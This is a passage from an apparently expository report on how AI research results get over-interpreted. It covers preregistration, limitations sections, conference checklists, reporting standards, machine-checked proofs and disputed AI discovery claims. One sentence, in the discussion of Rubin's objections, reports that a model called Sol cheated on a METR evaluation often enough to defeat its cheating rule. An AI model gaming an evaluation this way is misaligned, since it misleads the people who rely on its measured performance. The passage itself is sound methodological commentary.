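Mayo agrees with Lakens but warns against treating preregistration as only a social convention, since in her view selecting results weakens the evidence itself.

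### Rubin's objections

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, accepts that a strict plan helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, but describes two cases in which he thinks preregistration doesn't help.

One concerns readers who follow Popper instead of Mayo. Popper at one point measured severity as

p(e | h, b) / p(e | b),

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. Nothing in this ratio depends on how the researcher came to choose e or h. Popper expected scientists to be biased and relied on their colleagues to criticise them.

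Rubin gives the example of a researcher who plans three tests at the 5% level and reports only the one with a statistically significant result. For Mayo, the relevant error rate is the chance that at least one of the three is significant by chance alone, which is 14%. Rubin replies that if the researcher makes a claim about only one hypothesis, the tests of the other two are irrelevant to it, and the error rate is still 5%.

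This is correct for any single claim, but a reader who hears only about successes will meet far more false claims than the 5% suggests. Popper wanted evidence that would be improbable without the hypothesis, but his measure doesn't fully avoid the problem either. A score of 70% may meet that condition if it came from a single prompt but may not if it was the best of 20, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 can't tell which it was. Rubin can fairly answer that further tests will expose a false claim when others can repeat the test, but they can't if the questions are secret or the company has withdrawn the model.

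Rubin's other case concerns plans that researchers feel free to change. In the studies he cites, between 59% and 93% of preregistered psychology studies departed from their plans, and the average across five fields was about three quarters. Many of these changes are sensible. Suppose a researcher plans to mark answers with a program, finds that it rejects correct answers written as fractions, and switches to marking by hand. If the answers had been different, the researcher might have made some other sensible change. Nobody can calculate the true error rate, because the possible changes can't all be listed. Rubin concludes that such a study is no more transparent than one without a plan.

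He is right about the error rate, but his conclusion is too strong. Readers can see from the plan that the marking rule changed, and they can ask for the score under both rules. If both scores support the same conclusion, the change hardly matters; otherwise, readers learn how much the result depends on it, as they did with METR's three estimates. Lakens has made this reply, and Rubin objects that Mayo's severity concerns how a procedure would perform over many repetitions. But readers of AI research can seldom calculate an exact severity, and it still helps them to know about one influential choice.

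Rubin allows that preregistration works when researchers stick to the plan, but he thinks that is realistic only when they know their procedure very well, as in factory quality control. A benchmark test can come fairly close, because researchers can write the scoring program in advance, rehearse the whole analysis on an older model, and include rules for problems they can foresee. They won't foresee everything, though, and even a rule for a foreseen problem can fall short. METR had a rule for cheating, but it wasn't enough to produce a robust estimate when a model cheated as often as Sol did.

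### Research that has no hypothesis yet

Rubin also worries that a published plan makes researchers reluctant to abandon a poor analysis or explore their data. This is a serious concern in machine learning, where developing a method may mean changing it dozens of times. A researcher who had to fix every setting in advance would waste time testing versions that early results had already shown to be bad. According to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research. The paper suggests that researchers could register the procedure for choosing the settings, or run preliminary experiments first.

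Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, argue that most empirical machine-learning research is exploratory, but people usually treat it as confirmatory, meaning that it tests a claim. They want more confirmatory research, and also more exploratory research that aims at understanding and not only at a new method. On their view, exploratory work doesn't need to follow the rules for confirmatory research as long as it doesn't present its results as confirmatory. For example, "the best of 20 prompts scored 70%" is a good exploratory finding if the paper reports that the other 19 were tried.

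A researcher can also explore on half of the 400 questions and save the rest for a single final test. The final result is then less precise, because the margin of error around 70% is 6.4 points with 200 independent questions, instead of 4.5 with 400.

The boundary between the two kinds of research isn't sharp. Rubin notes that it has no agreed formal definition, and Herrmann and colleagues themselves call it an oversimplification. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* offers researchers a more practical question, which is whether the data have influenced their prediction. If so, those data can suggest the claim but usually can't test it severely, though Mayo's DNA example is an exception.

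Preregistration is still unusual in AI research. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) said that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) rarely discussed it. The paper proposed questions for a standard form and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study before anyone collects the data. The journal then can't reject the study because its result is disappointing, but a model may be out of date before the review is over. By 2021, major machine-learning conferences had hosted several workshops that accepted only preregistered work, and *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) discussed whether to make preregistration compulsory.

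These are proposals and trials, and most of the evidence about preregistration's effects comes from other fields. Lakens and colleagues, whom Mayo quotes, report that research on scientific practice supports the prediction that preregistration helps peers judge how severe a test was. That is a reason to try preregistration in AI research, but it doesn't show that preregistered AI papers would contain fewer false claims.

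## Writing a limitations section and what readers make of it

Even a carefully planned study has limitations, which are features that restrict the claims its results support. For example, a researcher who tests a model on 400 problems may have no access to its training data and only enough money to try one harness. Many authors now describe limitations in a separate section, and some conferences reject papers without one. It is less clear whether readers pay attention to these sections, and most of the evidence comes from medicine.

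### The REAL ML procedure

Machine-learning researchers had little guidance on limitations when Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, offered them a set of exercises to do while writing a paper. The exercises take at least an hour and three quarters:

1. For 15 minutes, authors look for sources of limitations. These include constraints they could not avoid, such as a dataset they could not obtain, problems they did not foresee, such as a failed experiment, and their own decisions. A list of nine common decision points runs from the choice of problem to datasets and metrics.
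2. For 30 minutes, they list the limitations on a worksheet and give the source and type of each. The seven types are fidelity to the real problem behind the study, generalisability, robustness, reproducibility, resource requirements, tensions between values such as accuracy and privacy, and vulnerability to mistakes and misuse.
3. For about ten minutes per limitation, they write down what they could have done instead, with the pros and cons. They also note what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and people affected by the technology need to know.
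4. For 25 minutes, they draft the text. They start with what they know and label any speculation. If space is short, they choose the limitations that most affect the findings.

In one example on the worksheet, researchers pay crowd workers to label social media comments as toxic. The labels are subjective, and users of the site might disagree. The researchers could have asked the users themselves or given the workers more detailed instructions. The last column restricts the paper's claims to what the workers considered toxic.

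The list of decision points also includes the research team's make-up, such as its training and outlook. This is close to Altmeyer and colleagues' recommendation that authors disclose human bias.

Smith and colleagues developed the exercises with 30 researchers. They interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers, each of whom used the latest draft of the exercises to look for limitations in a paper they had already made public. Six people with expertise in fields such as psychology and research ethics then commented on the draft. Finally, four machine-learning researchers worked through a near-final version on their own, using papers they had not yet submitted.

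When interview participants saw the types of limitation first, they tended to stick to the examples given, so Smith and colleagues moved the step on sources of limitations to the front. Without help, many participants described limitations only as a lack of generalisability or robustness, including two with more than five years' experience who had said they found limitations easy to recognise.

All four researchers in the last stage agreed that they felt better prepared to write about limitations than they would have been without the exercises. This is weak evidence, because the four were drawn from the developers' institutions and collaborators, and there was no comparison group. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether the exercises work in practice.

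The exercises also come late in a project, and several participants said they would have changed their research if they had thought about its limitations sooner. A researcher who first suspects contamination while writing the paper may only be able to admit it, though before the test they could have written new problems.

### Making a vague caveat useful

A stated limitation is more useful when it includes the source of the error, its likely direction and size, and the claim that the authors have to weaken because of it. "Our benchmark may be contaminated" is true of almost every public benchmark, and readers can't tell from it whether the score is too high by half a point or by 20.

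Suppose the researchers who tested the invented model search the web for their 400 problems before they know which ones it solved. They find 100 of them, with answers, on pages older than the model's training data. Then they divide up the score:

| Problems | Solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public copy found | 88 of 100 | 88% |
| No public copy found | 192 of 300 | 64% |
| All | 280 of 400 | 70% |

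Memorised answers would make the score too high. If the two groups of problems are equally hard, the model would have scored about 64% overall without the leak, so the leak added about six points. If the public problems are easier, it added less. The researchers could check whether they are easier by giving both groups to an older model whose training ended before the pages appeared.

The 95% interval for the 300 remaining problems runs from about 59% to 69%. It includes 65%, so the claim that the model solves at least 65% of unseen problems is now undecided. When the researchers counted all 400 problems as unseen, the claim "accuracy exceeds 65%" had a severity of 0.98. With the 300 problems, only "accuracy exceeds 58%" reaches that level. On the REAL ML worksheet, the entry might look like this:

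| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limitation | The answers to 100 of the 400 problems were online before the model's training ended. |
| Type | Generalisability |
| Source | The decision to use a public benchmark, and lack of access to the training data |
| Alternatives | Write 400 new problems. This would avoid the leak, but the score would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. |
| What people should know | The overall score is probably about six points too high as an estimate for unseen problems. |

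The researchers could then write:

> We found 100 of the 400 problems, with answers, on web pages older than the model's training data. The model solved 88% of these and 64% of the rest (95% interval 59% to 69%). If both groups are equally hard, memorisation raised the overall score by about six points. Our results therefore support only the claim that the model solves more than 58% of unseen problems, not that it solves 65%. Undetected leaks could make even the 58% figure too high.

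Sometimes researchers can't find out which problems leaked, but they can still work out how many leaks it would take to change the conclusion. If a share c of the problems leaked and the model solved all of them, its accuracy on the rest is

(0.70 − c) / (1 − c).

Accuracy on the problems that didn't leak is 67% if a tenth of the problems leaked and 60% if a quarter did. It drops below 65% if more than 57 of the 400 problems leaked. The calculation ignores chance variation, but readers can compare its results with what they know about the benchmark.

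A caveat needs evidence too. One participant in the REAL ML study objected to speculative warnings, comparing them to health advice for pregnant women that lasted for decades before anyone tested it and found no risk. Similarly, if a model did just as well on newly written problems, a stock warning about contamination would lead readers to doubt a sound result, the kind of underclaiming Bowman criticised.

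### What conferences require

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to attach a checklist to each paper, and rejects papers without one before any reviewer reads them. One item covers limitations. Authors answer "No" to state that their paper has limitations but does not discuss them, and "NA" to state that it has none. For its track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "No" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. A NeurIPS paper can therefore omit a limitations section as long as it includes the checklist.

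The rules are stricter at ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Every paper must have a section called "Limitations" before the references, and a paper without one is rejected without review. The section was optional until December 2023, though two of the main conferences had already begun to require it, EMNLP in 2022 and ACL in 2023. In its guidelines, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to name their strong assumptions, explain what would happen if these were false, and consider how far their claims depend on a small number of datasets, languages or runs.

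NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages, excluding references, the checklist and appendices, so a limitations section in the main text leaves less space for the results. ACL Rolling Review does not count the section towards the page limit, but does not allow it to contain new methods, analyses or results. The comparison of 88% with 64% would therefore have to appear in the results, where people who skip the limitations section will also see it.

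More than half of the participants in the REAL ML study raised the concern that reviewers would use their honesty about limitations against them. One said that reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another listed only three or four per paper, partly to avoid admitting too many. Several had played down limitations because reviewers value results that generalise.

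Both organisations have tried to reassure authors. NeurIPS (2022) pointed out that it may be worse if reviewers discover a limitation that the authors left out, and promised to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty. ACL Rolling Review makes the same promise. The promise is hard to enforce, because a reviewer can count a weakness against a paper without mentioning that the authors disclosed it. Smith and colleagues call for research on how reviewers respond to openness, and until someone does it, authors' fear of being penalised remains untested.

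Publishing the checklists could make authors more careful. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would include their completed checklists from then on. Readers as well as reviewers can then compare the answers with the paper.

NeurIPS has also tested a language model that comments on authors' checklists. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), over 70% of the authors surveyed found it useful, and over 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist answers. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict. An intention to revise is weak evidence of better disclosure, and the paper does not attribute changes in the submissions to the assistant.

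### What authors write

Nearly all papers comply with the ACL rules. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers published between 2020 and 2025. Before the section became mandatory, fewer than 10% of papers had one. Of the 15,944 papers accepted since then, only 95 (0.60%) lacked a dedicated section, and 50 of these discussed limitations elsewhere. By EMNLP 2025, every paper had a dedicated section.

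The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the statements in each section. It used a list of codes that the researchers had drawn up and that they revised after each round. The final list had 40 codes for limitations and ten for other content. These are some of the most common codes, and some that bear on over-interpretation:

| Content | Share of sections |
|---|---|
| Scope of the study, such as languages or model sizes left out | 62.9% |
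| Restrictions built into the method | 39.8% |
| Need for a lot of computing power | 20.5% |
| Weaknesses in measurement, such as a lack of fair comparisons | 6.0% |
| No theory or established cause for the result | 4.3% |
| Contamination | 1.8% |
| Future work (coded as non-limitation content) | 75.0% |
| Explicit warnings to readers, for instance against overclaiming (coded as non-limitation content) | 5.2% |

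The most common limitations tend to be the easiest to admit. "We tested only English" does a paper little harm, while "the model may have seen the answers" can undermine its main result. But many studies may not face contamination, and others may deal with it in the main text, which Thaeprasit and colleagues did not analyse, so the low figure doesn't prove that authors conceal it. Authors who did mention contamination were unusually likely to say next what they had done about it. They did so in 24.1% of cases, twice the 12.1% expected if the statements were in random order.

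The percentages depend on how reliable the labels are. Thaeprasit and colleagues had people label 150 sections independently and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well they agreed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.644, slightly below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff considered the minimum for even tentative conclusions. With the model added as another labeller, alpha was 0.647, so the model disagreed with people about as much as people disagreed with each other.

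Coders agreed well on the code for future work (0.822), less well on scope (0.637) and poorly on restrictions built into the method (0.341). Contamination came up in only one of the 150 papers, so agreement on it couldn't be measured. The check also covered only the 25 original codes, half the final number.

Over the six years, the share of limitations sections that mention scope rose from about 30% to over 65%. Mentions of the size or family of the models tested grew fastest, from 1.3% of sections to 17.5%. The new rule may have contributed, but large language models spread at the same time. The early figures also come from fewer than 100 sections a year, written by the few authors who chose to include one.

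Critics say that a compulsory section becomes a ritual, and some of these findings support them. By 2025, the median section was 139 words long, and the average number of different limitations at EMNLP had reached about three. That leaves about 46 words for each, while the contamination statement above takes about 80. The sections are also similar across the field. When Thaeprasit and colleagues compared 29 research areas on 40 limitations, about 97% of the pairings of area and limitation did not differ significantly from the average. But researchers who use the same models and benchmarks will share many limitations, so similar sections aren't necessarily thoughtless.

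The 75% figure for future work is weaker support than it seems. It counts every section with at least one such statement, and most of these sections also contain real limitations. In 2025, only 90 sections (1.4%) contained no real limitations. Even a sentence such as "We leave larger models to future work" lets a careful reader infer that the study did not include larger models, though not whether leaving them out affects its conclusions.

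Papers follow limitations with future work more often than chance would predict, a pattern Thaeprasit and colleagues call a "soft landing". When something other than another limitation came directly after a limitation, it was future work in 40.2% of cases, compared with 32.8% expected from a random order. They also found a "preemptive buffer", in which authors report strong results just before a weakness. Strong results made up 17.5% of the non-limitation statements directly before limitations, compared with an expected 11.8%. Before admitting that their method had performed worse than its competitors, authors reported a strong result 23.3% of the time, compared with an expected 9.1%.

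Thaeprasit and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from word order whether authors intended to soften a limitation, since it may simply be natural to write that a method works well in general but fails in one case. Lorelei Lingard and Christopher Watling, whom Smith and colleagues cite, distinguish between authors who confess their limitations to reviewers, authors who dismiss them, and authors who reflect on what they mean for the findings. Any of the three can soften a limitation. To tell them apart, a reader would have to read the whole paper and judge whether the authors had dealt with its most important weakness.

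### How readers respond to caveats

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested caveats in a randomised trial. They took the abstracts of 30 medical reviews that favoured a treatment and made two versions of each, one with a limitations section of one or two sentences (median 27 words) and one without. They then randomly assigned each of 300 clinicians to read one version of one abstract.

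Clinicians rated their confidence in the results on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who had seen the limitations gave an average of 4.4, and the others gave 4.6. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 runs from −0.4 to 0.7, so the trial rules out a drop in confidence of a full point, but not a small one. The limitations also made no significant difference to the clinicians' belief that the treatment could benefit patients (4.3 with them, 4.4 without).

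Yavchitz and colleagues suggest several reasons. The participants had all published clinical trials, and about half had written a systematic review, so they may have assumed the usual weaknesses without being told. Their confidence was already low. The added sentences were neutral in tone, and each abstract's conclusion stayed the same. In one example, the limitations section mentioned small, unblinded studies, two of which had closed early, but the next sentence still said the treatment "significantly increases" the likelihood of a response.

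The trial is good reason not to assume that a caveat in an AI paper corrects the impression created by the rest of the text, but it doesn't show that limitations sections are useless. A specific limitation that would surprise many readers, such as "a quarter of the problems were online with their answers", may affect them more than a familiar one such as "small sample sizes". People without research training may also react differently, though not necessarily with more caution. In the fake-assistant experiment by Kloft and colleagues, telling participants to expect poor performance did not remove the placebo effect.

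The trial also offers some evidence on the fear that stating limitations will get a paper rejected. Clinicians who saw the limitations rated the review's rigour at 4.4, compared with 4.1 among those who did not. The difference could be due to chance, but the lower end of the 95% interval is a loss of only about 0.2 points. About half of these clinicians had experience peer-reviewing systematic reviews, but they were not deciding whether to accept a paper, and conference reviewers might be less forgiving because papers compete for places.

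Experiments with news stories are somewhat more encouraging. In 2008, Jakob Jensen found that readers of articles about cancer research trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article included limitations and attributed them to the study's scientists. Lewis Bott and colleagues reported in 2019 that caveats made science stories seem more cautious without making them less interesting. These results suggest that authors can admit limitations without losing trust or attention. But readers can recognise that a story is cautious and still believe its main claim just as strongly, and Yavchitz and colleagues measured something closer to belief.

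A caveat also has to reach the reader. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Rachel Adams and colleagues worked with nine press offices on 312 press releases about health research. They suggested headlines and main claims that were no stronger than the evidence, added statements about whether the study could show cause and effect, or did both. About 20% of news stories included such a statement when the press release did, and almost none did otherwise.

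### Narrowing the headline claim

The most serious objection to limitations sections is that authors can use them to excuse an overstated abstract. They can make a bold claim in the abstract, qualify it on page nine, where most readers won't see it, and tell any critic that they disclosed the problem.

Overstated abstracts are also common in psychiatry. Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues (2017), in *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry*, examined 60 trials whose abstracts claimed that a treatment worked. They first classified the claim in the abstract and then, separately, the main results in the full text. In 20 of the 60, the abstract claimed more than the results supported, and in nine of these no main result was statistically significant. Some of the overstated abstracts described the treatment as promising even though they also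 called for replication or reported that the results were not significant.

These trials had to name their main outcomes, which made overstatement fairly easy to detect. AI papers often have no equivalent, so the figure of one in three can't be applied to them. But overstatement does occur in AI research. One example is the claim of higher predictive accuracy in the abstract of Kearns's thesis.

The best reply to the objection is that authors should narrow the headline claim itself. A 2014 trial by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues supports this. They took cancer-trial abstracts that presented the treatment favourably despite a non-significant main result, and rewrote them without the favourable slant. Then 300 clinicians each read one abstract, either original or rewritten. Those who read an original rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for those who read a rewritten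 version, even though the first group rated the trial as less rigorous than the second group did.

Boutron also worked on the trial of limitations sections. The two trials used different abstracts, so their results are not strictly comparable, and the 0.7-point effect is modest. Still, changing how an abstract presented its findings affected experienced clinicians' judgement of the treatment, while adding 27 words of limitations to an otherwise unchanged abstract had no detectable effect.

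The press-release trial supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. When a press release had a headline that matched the strength of the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% otherwise. This comparison may mislead, because press officers could ignore the trial's suggestions, and those who followed them may have differed in other ways. When the groups are compared as randomly assigned, the difference is only 56% against 52%. Adams and colleagues found no evidence that the more careful press releases got less coverage, which matters to authors who fear that a modest claim will go unnoticed.

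The abstract for the invented model could therefore say that the model solved 64% of the 300 problems for which the researchers found no public copy. It should not say "the model solves 70% of problems" and leave the leak to the limitations section. Gurnee and Tegmark made a similar change when they toned down their claim about "literal world models". For the Erdős problems, the accurate headline was that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems listed as open. Weil's post had called the problems previously unsolved, so adding "we have not checked whether anyone had solved them before" would have contradicted it.

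Limitations sections remain useful after such a change. Someone who wants to build on the work needs to know how the researchers searched for leaks and which languages and harnesses they did not try, and an abstract has no room for those details. The limitations section is a good place for them, as long as readers can understand the abstract's claims correctly without it.

A narrow claim can become broader when someone else summarises it. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Typically, a model turned a result about the participants in one study into a general statement in the present tense. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B over-generalised in 26–73% of cases, and most models still did so when the prompt asked for accuracy.

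Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones by people and found that the models' had 4.85 times the odds of containing broad generalisations. In their abstract, they describe this as nearly five times more likely, which is an over-interpretation, because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of human summaries over-generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 55% of the models' did, less than three times as many. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the rates may be different now. Authors can't control such summaries, but they can check how a few current chatbots summarise their abstract before publication and reword any sentence that loses its qualification.

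## Independent checks and shared reporting standards

Authors can describe only the limitations they know about, and they may leave some of those out. Outsiders can find limitations the authors missed or left out if they have enough information. Thomas Bloom could refute Weil's claim about the Erdős problems because the problems and the papers that solved them were public. When a company announces a result from a model that nobody else can use, outsiders have much less information for checking it.

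### What an outsider needs

What the researchers share determines how well others can check the invented model's score of 280 out of 400. The table lists four kinds of check, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | A full account of the methods and results | Missing controls, and claims that go beyond the results |
| Re-mark the stored answers | The problems, the answer key and the transcripts (complete records of what the model wrote and did) | Marking errors, cheating, and answers the model recalled from training |
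| Rerun the test | The same problems, the harness and access to the model | Lucky runs, and prompts chosen for their high scores |
| Design a new test | Access to the model, and fresh problems | Contamination, shortcuts, and claims that hold only for the original problems |

Rerunning a test can't show whether a model memorised the answers, because a model that scored 70% that way will score about 70% again. Ruling out memorisation requires problems the model can't have seen, such as a held-out set that the test's makers keep secret. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, now runs a programme of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it tests models on blind data, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

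Outsiders also need to be free to publish what they find. Suppose an outside test has a 30% chance of supporting a false claim, and the company lets testers publish only favourable reports. Every published report will then be favourable, whether or not the claim is true. Readers who know beforehand that a test is under way can treat a missing report as a bad sign.

### Three reporting standards

Reporting standards specify what developers should disclose, which helps most with the weaker checks. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 covers benchmarks more generally, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025)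 applies to developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, which EU law calls systemic risk.

| Item | STREAM | NIST draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary proposal by researchers | Voluntary government guidance | Voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act |
| Form | 28 criteria in six categories, with model examples | Practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results | Commitments on assessing and reducing risks, including rules for evaluations |
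| Main reader | The public | Whoever the evaluator reports to | The EU's AI Office |
| What the results are for | Judging a dangerous ability | Whatever purpose the evaluator has stated | Estimating how likely and how severe each systemic risk is |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Not required | Required, with two exemptions |

STREAM is the most useful of the three to someone who has only the published report. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* goes further by requiring independent outsiders to evaluate the model, but it exempts a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator or whose model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a developer could avoid outside evaluation by citing the kind of evidence that needs checking.

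A standard can also leave out the step at which over-interpretation happens. The best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents, which act by using tools. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises the issue of such agents' reliability. An agent that scores 70% may solve the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may solve each task 70% of the time. Over three attempts, the first agent succeeds every time on 70% of tasks and the second on only 34%, a large difference for someone who depends on the agent.

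There is little evidence on compliance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM criteria. Each report included useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on example test items and on the conditions under which testers tried to elicit the model's abilities, both of which an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Because the reports came out before STREAM, the comparison can't show whether the standard improves reporting.

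### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians have a check that most AI researchers lack. They can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure on 29 November. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated the construction used in two others. OpenAI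 withdrew all three and revised 14 more. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

Even for those, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof based on (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. ChatGPT produced a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the argument they had supplied was wrong.

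They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result. On 8 September, the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma, and it is proved differently.

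The mismatch probably doesn't affect the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to build on the written lemma can't rely on the Lean check. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. This limits fully automatic translation, but an expert can still compare one paper with its code.

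The formal theorem also has to match the announced result. If a definition in Lean accidentally describes objects that don't exist, any statement about all such objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions, even if they skip the proof.

Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either. When OpenAI announced an earlier batch of results in August, it said nobody had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant, and Lean had verified just one.

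How the model arrived at a proof is a separate question. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said to treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group of results answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. Judging how well the model solves open problems also requires knowing where it failed, although those failures don't affect whether a given proof is correct. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures.

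An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies disclose the model, the prompts and the computing time. OpenAI disclosed the average computing time, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. Engadget reported that the group had "confirmed" the breakthroughs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group said its involvement did not validate them.

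OpenAI has since made one claim that outsiders can't check at all. On 26 October, it announced that its model had proved the existence part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until it is convinced that the proof is correct. A private review before publication is a reasonable precaution, but because OpenAI announced the result before the review was over, everyone else has to take it on trust.

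### Who found the enzyme system

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

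About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic published the results as a preprint that other scientists had not yet reviewed.

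The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies of the enzyme itself. The company claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this within days. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been studying the system for four years and had found the repeats and the protein more than a year earlier. The team had not published this work, but had used Claude for coding and drafting and shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any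 user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication.

Several claims are easy to confuse here, and they need different evidence:

- Other biologists can look for the system in the DNA sequences. Mestre doesn't deny that it exists, and his own account supports it.
- Dated records from Copenhagen could show that Mestre's team found it first. Anthropic's search of the published literature could not have revealed this.
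- Whether Claude found it without their help depends on what was in its training data and prompts. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic did not describe the precise prompts.

Even if Mestre's team was first, Claude may not have used its work. Two groups can find the same thing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial. One useful test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team made its discovery. If that model also picked out the system, Claude would not have needed the team's findings. If it failed, that might only be because older models are less capable.

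Some news coverage went beyond the evidence. On 29 September, after Mestre spoke out, the summary of Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) stated that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", although Anthropic's scientists had chosen the kind of search, written the instructions and run the experiments. It would be more accurate to say that Claude's agents picked out the system in a search that Anthropic's scientists had set up, and this would remain true whoever turns out to have been first.

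### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

Anthropic and Mestre began arguing only after the announcement, when each had a position to defend. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and write down what each side expects before anyone sees the results. Ideally, someone neutral runs the test, and both sides commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

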